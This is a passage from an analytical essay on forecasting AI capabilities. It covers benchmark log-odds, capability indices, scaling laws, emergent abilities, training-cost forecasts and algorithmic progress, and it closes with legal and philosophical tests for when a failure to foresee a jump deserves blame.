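| MMLU, to June 2022 | 44% to 67.5% | 23.5 | 1.0 |
| MATH, June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 19.3 | 0.8 |
| MMLU, June 2022 to June 2023 | 67.5% to 86.4% | 18.9 | 1.1 |

MMLU scores rose by fewer points in the second year than in the first, but by slightly more in log-odds, so the smaller point gain did not reflect a slowdown.

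On the better scale, the 2021 crowd's forecasts for June 2022 amounted to a rise of 0.7 on MATH and 0.5 on MMLU, so the crowd expected fairly similar progress on both. Actual progress was about twice the forecast on MMLU and about four times the forecast on MATH, so MATH still shows a leap when measured this way.

The rise from 2% to 4% that Todd underrated is an increase of 0.71 in log-odds. That is close to the increase from 10% to 20% (0.81) and far larger than the increase from 10% to 12% (0.20).

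Log-odds can mislead too. On a benchmark of 300 problems, going from one solved problem to three is a rise of 1.1, as much as MMLU gained in its second year, and could easily be luck. The formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and measured from that baseline, the first-year gain is 1.3 instead of 1.0. MMLU's rise from 88.7% in 2024 to 90.2% in 2025 is 0.16 if the highest achievable score is 100%, but 0.45 if it is 93%.

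### One index from many benchmarks

A single benchmark distinguishes between models only while they score in the middle of its range, which often lasts a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that each model m has one ability C and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a:

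ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through a third model tested on both. Reducing ability to one number is crude. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability implied and worse on one with images.

The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Under the formula, such steady progress can look like a leap. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, it raises the log-odds by 2.2 a year, so the best score stays near zero for a long time and then goes from 10% to 90% in two years.

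This makes the MATH result look less surprising. Before 2024, ability rose by about 0.35 units a year. If MATH had a slope of 4, its rise of 2.6 would equal just under two years of ordinary progress, and it came about 16 months after the benchmark's release. But nobody could have known the slope in 2021, because estimating it requires models at different points on the curve, and every model was at the bottom. Ho and colleagues face the same problem with the newest benchmarks, whose difficulty they think they overestimate.

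Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast from their index. Someone who extended the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They chose that date, when the first of these models appeared, because it was the worst for the forecast.

A small error on the index can be a large error on a benchmark. In the best fit with one change of pace, ability rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. A forecaster who kept to the older rate would be 0.34 units too low after a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, that error could mean forecasting 20% when the actual score is 49%. A reviewer could therefore see the same miss as a shocking jump or a modest error, depending on whether they looked only at the benchmark or only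 at the index.

The index is not a reliable way to detect such changes. In simulations with no acceleration, the method of Ho and colleagues still detected one 38% of the time. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method always detected it, only about 40% of all detections would be correct, and the rest would be false positives.

### The older trend or the newer one

When the pace of progress changes, forecasters can project from either the earlier trend or the later one. On Epoch AI's own version of the index, which uses larger units, the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Todd's forecasts from early 2025 were often halfway between the two trends, and they also gave too little weight to a further acceleration.

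If one trend implies a gain of 8 points in a year and the other implies 15, the midpoint of 11.5 is a reasonable single guess for a forecaster who thinks each equally likely to hold. But the forecaster's interval should cover both 8 and 15. A narrow interval around the midpoint, such as 10 to 13, would miss the result whichever trend held.

There were also good reasons to expect a return to the older pace. The faster stretch was short, and a new technique can give a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author still expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable fraction of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. A reviewer can check that mechanism, but not a general feeling that fast trends don't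 last.

Evidence for the newer trend became much stronger over the following year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to data up to a certain date, tested how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this with later dates. On three of four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so a forecaster of other abilities had less reason to adopt the faster trend.

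By late 2026, the top score on the index had risen faster than even the faster trend. The best model scored 154 in November 2025. A year at the old pace would have brought the top score to about 162, and a year at the new pace to about 169. Globaia, a site that charts the index, puts it at 174. Some of the excess may come from changes in the index itself, since Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model in November 2026, and the original GPT-4's score is now 122 instead of about 126.

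Methods other than trend lines also underestimated reasoning models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether AI judges could estimate a model's ability from how it solved easy problems. The judges' errors were about a fifth as large as those of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. It is hard to blame people for failing to extrapolate to these models when judges with access to the models' full answers also underestimated them.

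### Is the growth exponential?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also disputed the shape of the trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. They presented the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast.

The simple version was contradicted in February 2026, the month the paper came out. This kind of curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. At that point, in mid-2025, the best models had horizons of about two hours, so the curve tops out at about four hours. METR's February estimate was 12 hours, and even the low end of its range was 5.3 hours.

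Ge and colleagues also proposed a more careful model, which multiplies an S-curve for general ability by one for reasoning. It agreed with METR's exponential until about July 2026, then predicted a flattening unless another breakthrough came. The flattening has not appeared, as the index kept rising through late 2026.

In February, it was sensible to give a plateau some probability, because 15 data points can't rule one out. But the S-curve's close fit was a weak reason to expect one. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues had fitted their curve to minimise that error, while METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

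Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but a forecaster can't infer from this when it will happen. One of its examples of an S-curve is the airspeed record, which, according to AI Impacts, rose by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and then by 129 a year. Someone who predicted in 1955 that aircraft speeds would level off would have been right eventually, but badly wrong about the next decade.

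Part of the dispute comes from the choice of vertical axis. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons grow exponentially with their capability index, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the index is the same progress as horizons growing 7.6-fold a year. On linear axes, that progress is a straight line when plotted as index scores but curves steeply upwards when plotted as time horizons. To judge whether growth was surprising, a reviewer therefore has to compare it with what the forecaster predicted on the scale they used, rather than rely on the shape of the curve.

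### Which cases to count

After a jump, a critic can pick a reference class in which jumps are common, and a defender can pick one in which they are rare. For MATH, the defender could cite the 1.4% figure for data points in the history of technology, and the critic could cite LAMBADA and other language benchmarks that fell quickly. Reviewers can limit this by choosing the class before they calculate, ideally with help from someone who doesn't know the outcome, and by reporting results for two or three reasonable classes. If the verdict is the same for all of them, the choice doesn't matter. For MATH, every class here except one made up of hand-picked leaps puts the chance of a leap within ten months below 20%, but none justifies an upper limit that rules out a leap.

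Another objection is that benchmarks are not a fair sample of tasks. Their makers want them to be hard at first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score 0.1% to 10%, and cites a benchmark designer who would like questions so hard that even a model three times better would score zero. Scores on a new test may also be low because few people have tried to raise them, so we should expect quick gains. Tests on which nobody makes progress tend to drop out of the statistics. Of 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected, only 51% had results from three or more dates, and their curves included only records with at least five entries. Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that developers often report or researchers often cite.

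This selection matters less if the benchmark under review was selected in the same way. MATH was designed to be hard, and large laboratories soon began working on it, so other such tests are the right comparison. The same rates would be misleading for a forecast of how many lawyers use AI, because nobody chose that question for its low starting score and no laboratory can train a model directly to raise the number.

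Public evidence is also limited. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, too few to estimate how one depends on the other. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's programme. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, all 52 results share that bias, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among 52 separate studies would be.

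Costa also found that changing the test can change the apparent pace of progress. Seven systems had time horizons on both the old and new versions of METR's task suite, and the differences between their log time horizons were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. That alone would turn METR's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year into about 4.2-fold. The correction is uncertain because it is based on only seven systems, but even the top of Costa's range gives only about 5.2-fold, so the new test can't explain tenfold growth a year. Most of the acceleration was real, and a forecaster who dismissed it in early 2026 as a side effect of the new tasks could have checked this with a short calculation.

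## What scaling trends and emergent abilities allowed people to predict

Forecasters can sometimes identify the next jump by calculation, whereas a base rate gives only the frequency of jumps. Since 2020, researchers have had formulas that predict some properties of an AI model before anyone trains it. After a jump, critics often argue that people should have used these formulas. That criticism is fair only if, by the evidence cutoff, a method existed that would have predicted the jump, someone had shown that it worked on similar cases, and the forecaster could get the data to use it.

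A jump that fails this test may still have been foreseeable, because people can reasonably give something a 30% chance without a formula. But predicting it would have required more than calculation.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Its loss, or prediction error, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. This is the logarithmic score again, with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

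In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models get more computing power. Ten times the computing power lowers it by about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the effects of model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to results from over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. L is the model's loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of word fragments in the training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The estimated values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

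DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their formula for estimating loss from model size and amount of training data gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.5%.

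The formula can't convert a 0.05 difference in loss into a 7.5-point difference on an exam. A forecast based on computing power alone would have predicted no gain.

Loss is an average over everything in the text, so it can hide large changes in one ability. Suppose that one fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model goes from guessing among 1,000 possible answers to always being right. Its loss on those fragments falls by ln 1,000, or 6.9, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007, which is too little to notice.

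### What OpenAI calculated before GPT-4

In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's loss can be predictable even when its specific abilities are not. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. They argued that predictable loss gives companies a reason to build larger models, while unpredictable abilities make it hard to know what those models will do.

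A year later, OpenAI showed that a laboratory could predict more than loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, it also registered forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

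The coding forecast worked by measuring very low success rates. If a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it will almost always score zero on a single attempt, but its 0.1% success rate is still a usable data point. OpenAI found that the average of −log(success rate) fell as a power law in compute, and extended that curve to GPT-4.

The method had limits. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. The report also describes a capability that OpenAI found hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task measures resistance to outcome bias by testing whether a model can judge a bet by its odds when it knows how the bet turned out.

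OpenAI could therefore have predicted some of GPT-4's coding ability in 2022, but outsiders could not, because they did not know the smaller models' results or how much computing power was used to train GPT-4.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many cases like three-digit addition. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. Some of the cases were techniques rather than tasks, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, which helped only models above a certain size.

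Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and its errors are independent. If only a fully correct answer counts, its expected score is q¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Fully correct answers |
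|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The ability to do a single step improves gradually, while the score on the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, and most of the sudden jump disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of apparent cases of emergence came from two metrics. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

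Steady gains in per-step accuracy can look like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count, which explains much of what looked mysterious about emergence. Reviewers can therefore check whether anyone had measured partial success before the cutoff. But a smooth curve is useful to a forecaster only if they can extend it accurately, and small errors in the per-step forecast become large errors in the share of fully correct answers. On a ten-step task with independent errors, a forecast of 93% accuracy per step gives 48% fully correct answers, and a forecast of 97% gives 74%.

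The strict score is also often the one that matters. For example, one false step invalidates a ten-step mathematical proof. Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that strict scoring could hide gradual gains, and that some multiple-choice tasks showed sudden gains too.

The choice of metric also doesn't obviously explain why some methods go from harmful to helpful. Writing out solutions lowered the largest GPT-2's score on MATH, but it became essential to later models such as Minerva. A forecaster who extrapolated from careful measurements of small models would have wrongly predicted that writing out solutions would keep lowering scores.

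### Predicting emergence

Average scores were easier to predict than scores on single tasks. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) extrapolated scores to models with ten times the computing power. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average of a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks and 18 points for individual tasks, an error that could easily hide a jump.

Scores on multiple-choice benchmarks are hard to predict partly because a forecaster has to predict how much probability a model will give to the wrong options as well as the correct one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models, with up to about 13 billion parameters, on 12 such benchmarks. As models grow, the probability they give to the correct option rises fairly predictably.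 But to score a point, a model has to give the correct option more probability than each of the others. If the correct option rises from 10% to 15% while a wrong one rises from 9% to 16%, the model loses the point even though it gives the correct option more probability than before.

Meta made a good forecast for one multiple-choice benchmark. Before training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it predicted the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of science questions, then used results from other models to convert that loss into a score. The forecast extended over about four orders of magnitude in computing power and only slightly underestimated the actual score, although smaller models could already answer many of the questions.

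*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) addresses the harder case, where existing models do no better than chance. Extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of extra training, the researchers could estimate when the ability would appear without any. They tested this method on four benchmarks with open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. In the best cases, it worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power, which gives about a year's notice if training compute doubles every six months.

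Chance differences between training runs limit all these methods. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some artificial tasks, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models got larger, but someone with only one run at each size, as laboratories usually have for frontier models, could see either a smoome improvement or a sudden jump. This happened even with continuous metrics, so random variation is a different explanation from Schaeffer's.

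Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when induction would appear within each training run. Induction is the ability to notice that a pattern has occurred earlier in a text and continue it the same way. Models develop it after they form a simpler internal mechanism that tracks the previous word. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random starting values, and induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The simpler mechanism typically appeared 975 steps before induction.

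Howe turned this into a rule that induction would follow the mechanism by 825 to 1,125 steps, fixed the rule in advance, and tested it on new models:

- With a wider model and less repetition in the text, induction arrived within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs.
- With a different artificial language, it did so in 9 of 10.
- Changing the pace of training would have broken the fixed interval, so Howe replaced it with a proportional one, running from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the mechanism appeared. In a third test, this worked in 5 of 5 runs.

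These are real forecasts. The first interval is only 300 steps wide, about a sixth of the range over which the original 30 models acquired induction. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, because it detected the jump as it was happening. Early, gradual improvement at the task itself had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing of the jump, so at least in this case, a smoother metric could not replace knowledge of the mechanism.

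Howe also trained models that could not acquire induction, to see whether the rule would raise false alarms. It raised none in the original language, but it raised one in each of the 10 runs in a language designed to make the simpler mechanism useful for other reasons. Adding an early sign of the ability itself as a second condition solved the problem in that language.

Howe's own language models all had one or two layers. The public models in which Howe checked that the mechanism appears before the ability had at most about a billion parameters. Howe registered the tests in a public code repository that Howe controlled, and says the work does not show that the method can be used on frontier models. For most abilities that people worry about, nobody knows what the earlier mechanism would be.

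The table puts the methods in order:

| Published | Target of the prediction | Largest models tested | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Loss | 1.5 billion parameters | Anyone able to train small models |
| March 2022 | Loss, from model size and data | 70 billion | Anyone able to train small models |
| March 2023 | Loss and coding scores | GPT-4 (size unpublished) | OpenAI |
| January 2024 | Average benchmark scores | Large published models | Anyone |
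| July 2024 | Score on one benchmark | 405 billion | Meta |
| November 2024 | When a score will rise above chance | 13 billion | Anyone with open models |
| July 2026 | When one ability will appear during training | Two layers | Anyone who can inspect the model during training |

Forecasters who predicted MATH scores in September 2021 had only the information in the first row of the table. They could have calculated a larger model's loss but not its score, so the jump on MATH fails the test for foreseeability. Even by 2026, an outsider could not have used the table to calculate when the next frontier model would gain a particular new ability.

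Experts still disagreed about much broader questions. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 allowed for anything from a stall to a dramatic acceleration by 2030, which suggests that scaling laws could not settle what AI will be able to do.

### Same loss, different ability

Scaling laws for loss describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. From 2024, developers got large gains from the stage after it, when models learn by reinforcement learning to solve problems. OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses in late 2026, and the figures show how little those losses reveal about the later gains. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives them along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

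| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who had known o3's exact pretraining loss would have expected a model about as good as GPT-4o and worse than GPT-4.5. Pretraining loss also didn't distinguish three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which each had a loss of 0.279 but had index scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so their losses are not comparable.

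The relationship between pretraining loss and capability changed again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Reasoning models had improved fast while loss was almost flat. When loss began to fall faster, capability measures did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

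Some of the break in 2026 may have been predictable. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that it fits what people already knew. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president described the model that came out around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. This is plausible, but those facts are much easier to connect after seeing the graph. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reports a concern that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

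Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores comes close, but it is about right for outsiders, who didn't have the losses until November 2026.

### The cost of the largest training run

Using a scaling law to predict future models also requires a forecast of its inputs. One input is computing power, which depends on what companies are willing to spend, and people can forecast spending without knowing anything about emergence.

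*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. According to Ajeya Cotra, the superforecasters' and experts' medians for 2030 were between about $100 million and $180 million. By July 2023, an estimate from Epoch AI already exceeded the 2024 forecast. By October 2024, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* had recorded $178 million for the most expensive run of a single year, which put spending at the top of the 2030 range about six years early.

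The participants wrote down their reasons. Hadshar found that low forecasts mostly came from estimating the current cost and applying a modest multiplier. These forecasters argued that:

- costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years
- the growth in computing power could not continue for much longer
- large technology companies were cutting costs
- a shortage of text would keep language models small
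- cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset any increase in size.

People who made high forecasts started from what a company could afford, or what governments had spent on past megaprojects, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards that level. They also pointed to competition between rich companies.

A simple calculation could have tested these arguments. Early in 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute was doubling about every six months, or about every ten months among the largest models. The superforecasters' own forecasts implied that the price of computing power would halve every 4.1 years. Starting from their $10 million in October 2022, this gives:

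| Assumption | End of 2024 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every 6 months | $140 million | $207 billion |
| Compute doubles every 10 months | $42 million | $2.2 billion |
| Tournament medians | $35 million (superforecasters) | $100–180 million (both groups) |

The forecast for 2024 is close to the slower trend, so it was reasonable given the public evidence. But the forecast for 2030 is less than a tenth of the trend's value for that year. The superforecasters could defend it only by arguing that growth would slow very soon, to a doubling every two and a half to four years.

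Growth had to slow eventually, as the $207 billion figure shows, but the limit was far above $180 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $250 billion in 2021, so a $1 billion training run would have cost it less than 0.5% of that. This miss comes closest of any in this section to passing the test, because the method existed, the trend had held for about a decade, and the data were public.

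The participants had one good excuse for forecasting too low for 2024. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, but did not announce it until the following March. That run probably cost more than $35 million, so their starting point of $10 million was out of date, and they had no way to look this up. However, the question counted unreleased models, and Hadshar notes that the participants did not raise the possibility that the largest run might be secret.

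Discussion made the experts' forecasts worse. A commenter on Cotra's essay reports that the experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and then lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, suspected groupthink. He may be right, but the experts could also have found the arguments for a slowdown persuasive.

People who expected fast growth made mistakes too. In 2020, Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete an $80 million training run by the end of 2021, which seems to have been too early. She also forecast a $1 billion run by 2025 for the Bio Anchors model of when transformative AI might arrive. This looked less likely to her after technology shares fell in 2022, but in August 2023 she again thought that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

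### Algorithmic progress

Besides money and chips, AI capability depends on algorithmic progress, the improvements in training methods and data that let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold every year.

If algorithmic progress is equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power each year, and the computing power of training runs also grows fourfold a year, the two together are equivalent to a 24-fold annual increase. Algorithmic progress then accounts for ln 6 / ln 24, or 56%, of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who extended only the trend in computing power would expect one year's progress to take 2.3 years.

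Forecasters had been raising their estimates of this pace for some time. In 2020, Cotra assumed that the computing power needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, though Hadshar reports that Cotra had spent very little time on the question. An OpenAI study from the same year found halving times of 13 to 16 months, and an estimate from late 2022 was nine months. Sixfold progress a year means halving in under five months. These figures are not directly comparable, since the early ones came from narrow tasks, mostly image recognition. Cotra reasoned that progress on general abilities would be slower, which was a sensible argument but now looks wrong.

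The true rate of efficiency gains in AI training remains uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* puts the rate for catching up with an earlier frontier model as high as 60-fold a year. A commenter objects that this result depends on a few models whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

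The low estimate probably misses something too, because Patel and Han studied only pretraining, and their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what frontier models use. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements are worth more at larger scales. In an invented example, a method saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who tests such a method on a small model could reasonably conclude that it hardly matters.

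Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the best in the world when they came out. Outsiders had usually estimated higher numbers. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for the experiments that lead to better methods.

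An outsider who put those estimates into a correct scaling law would have started from the wrong input. Lawmakers made a similar assumption. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models, according to 机器之心. A model could therefore advance the frontier without reaching the threshold.

Outsiders can partly avoid this problem by extending the trend in ability over time, as Ho and colleagues did with their index. Such a trend includes the effect of better algorithms even if nobody can measure that effect. The forecast still depends on new methods arriving at the usual rate, and reasoning models raised that rate in 2024.

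## When a failure to foresee deserves blame

The participants in the 2022 tournament could have foreseen a much higher cost for the largest training run of 2030, but that alone doesn't make them blameworthy. To blame someone for missing a jump, a reviewer has to show that the person had a duty to look for evidence and the means to do so, and that they looked carelessly or not at all. The reviewer must also show that a careful search would probably have changed the forecast. Someone who skipped papers that contained no useful evidence was careless, but their carelessness didn't cause them to miss the jump.

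### What a doctor should have known in 1947

Courts often have to decide whether ignorance is an excuse. On 13 October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England, and both became paralysed from the waist down. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, had injected their spines with anaesthetic from glass ampoules, which the hospital stored in phenol, a disinfectant. Some phenol had seeped into the ampoules through cracks too fine to see.

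In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), all three Court of Appeal judges rejected the men's claim of negligence. Graham knew that phenol would be dangerous in the spine, and he inspected every ampoule for cracks. He did not know that a crack could be invisible, and according to the expert evidence, neither did most competent anaesthetists in 1947. The profession in Britain first learned of the danger from a textbook published in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." He added that a hospital which kept using the method after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

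Lord Justice Morris asked what an anaesthetist knew or ought reasonably to have known at the time, not simply what Graham knew, and said that the medical literature of the period was relevant. A doctor who had stopped reading it could not have pleaded ignorance as a defence.

Some other hospitals dyed the phenol a deep colour, which would have made a leak obvious. Graham had never heard of this precaution, and the only British paper anyone could find on the storage method did not mention it. The judges refused to infer negligence just because other hospitals used the dye. A reviewer should be equally slow to infer it just because someone predicted a jump in AI.

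A whole profession can have standards that are too low, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, the American judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable after a storm sank the barges they were towing. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugboat companies supplied them, but Hand thought the whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. Unlike Graham, who had no reason to suspect invisible cracks, the owners knew about storms and radios. So a forecaster who had reason to look at some evidence may still deserve blame for ignoring it, even if everyone else ignored it too.

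Foreseeability in law also depends on the kind of harm. A careless person is liable only for the kind of damage that a reasonable person should have foreseen, according to a judgment on BAILII, a database of court decisions, that summarises the rule from the first *Wagon Mound* case of 1961. By the same reasoning, someone who should have foreseen higher scores in mathematics is not automatically at fault for missing a new ability to break into computers. A reviewer would have to show that the earlier evidence pointed to that ability too.

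### Expectations and earlier failures

In *Should Have Known* (2017), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that people should have known something if others were entitled to expect them to know it, usually because of a role they held or a practice they took part in. Patients are entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with medicine, but not a neighbour who gives them advice, even if the neighbour owns the same textbooks.

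Before blaming an AI forecaster for missing a jump in capability, a reviewer has to identify who was relying on the forecaster and what entitled them to do so, even if the evidence was easy to find. A contract or a public promise would make both clear. A large social media following would be less conclusive, because many readers may depend on a person who never offered to keep them informed.

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) deals with people who act on a mistaken belief that they could have corrected earlier. In one of her examples, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages its eyes. The doctor did not know about the danger, having failed to read a medical journal that described it. Smith calls the earlier failure a "benighting act", and the doctor's ignorance is culpable because it resulted from that act.

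It is hard to say how much blame an adviser deserves for missing a jump, beyond the blame for the carelessness that led to it. Suppose two AI advisers skip the same important paper, and a jump then occurs in the field that one of them covers. Only one of them has missed a jump, but they were equally careless. A reviewer judging their conduct should criticise both, or the verdict will depend on luck.

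Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have objected that this kind of tracing rarely reaches a choice that deserves blame. If an adviser is ignorant because they didn't read a paper, they are to blame for the ignorance only if they were to blame for not reading it. If they sincerely believed they had read enough, we have to ask whether they were to blame for that belief, which takes us to an earlier failure, and so on. The chain ends only at a moment when the adviser knew they ought to look and chose not to. Such moments are uncommon, and an outsider can hardly ever identify one.

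William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that blame doesn't require such a moment. People can be responsible for ignorance that results from laziness, arrogance or a habit of dismissing unwelcome views, if we could reasonably have expected them to do better in their circumstances. An adviser who dismisses every report of fast progress may never think "I ought to read this", but is still at greater fault than one who read the reports and misjudged them.

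This reply seems right for most professional forecasting, although a reviewer still has the difficult task of deciding what was reasonable to expect. The objection also matters less for deciding whether a miss was culpable than for deciding how to feel about the person. A court can find that a doctor fell below the standard of the profession without proving that the doctor knowingly did wrong, and reviewers can judge AI forecasters the same way. To call a forecaster reckless or dishonest, though, they need evidence about what the forecaster was thinking.

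### Failing to predict and failing to prepare

Whether someone should have prepared for the jump is a separate question from whether they should have predicted it, and it can have a different answer.

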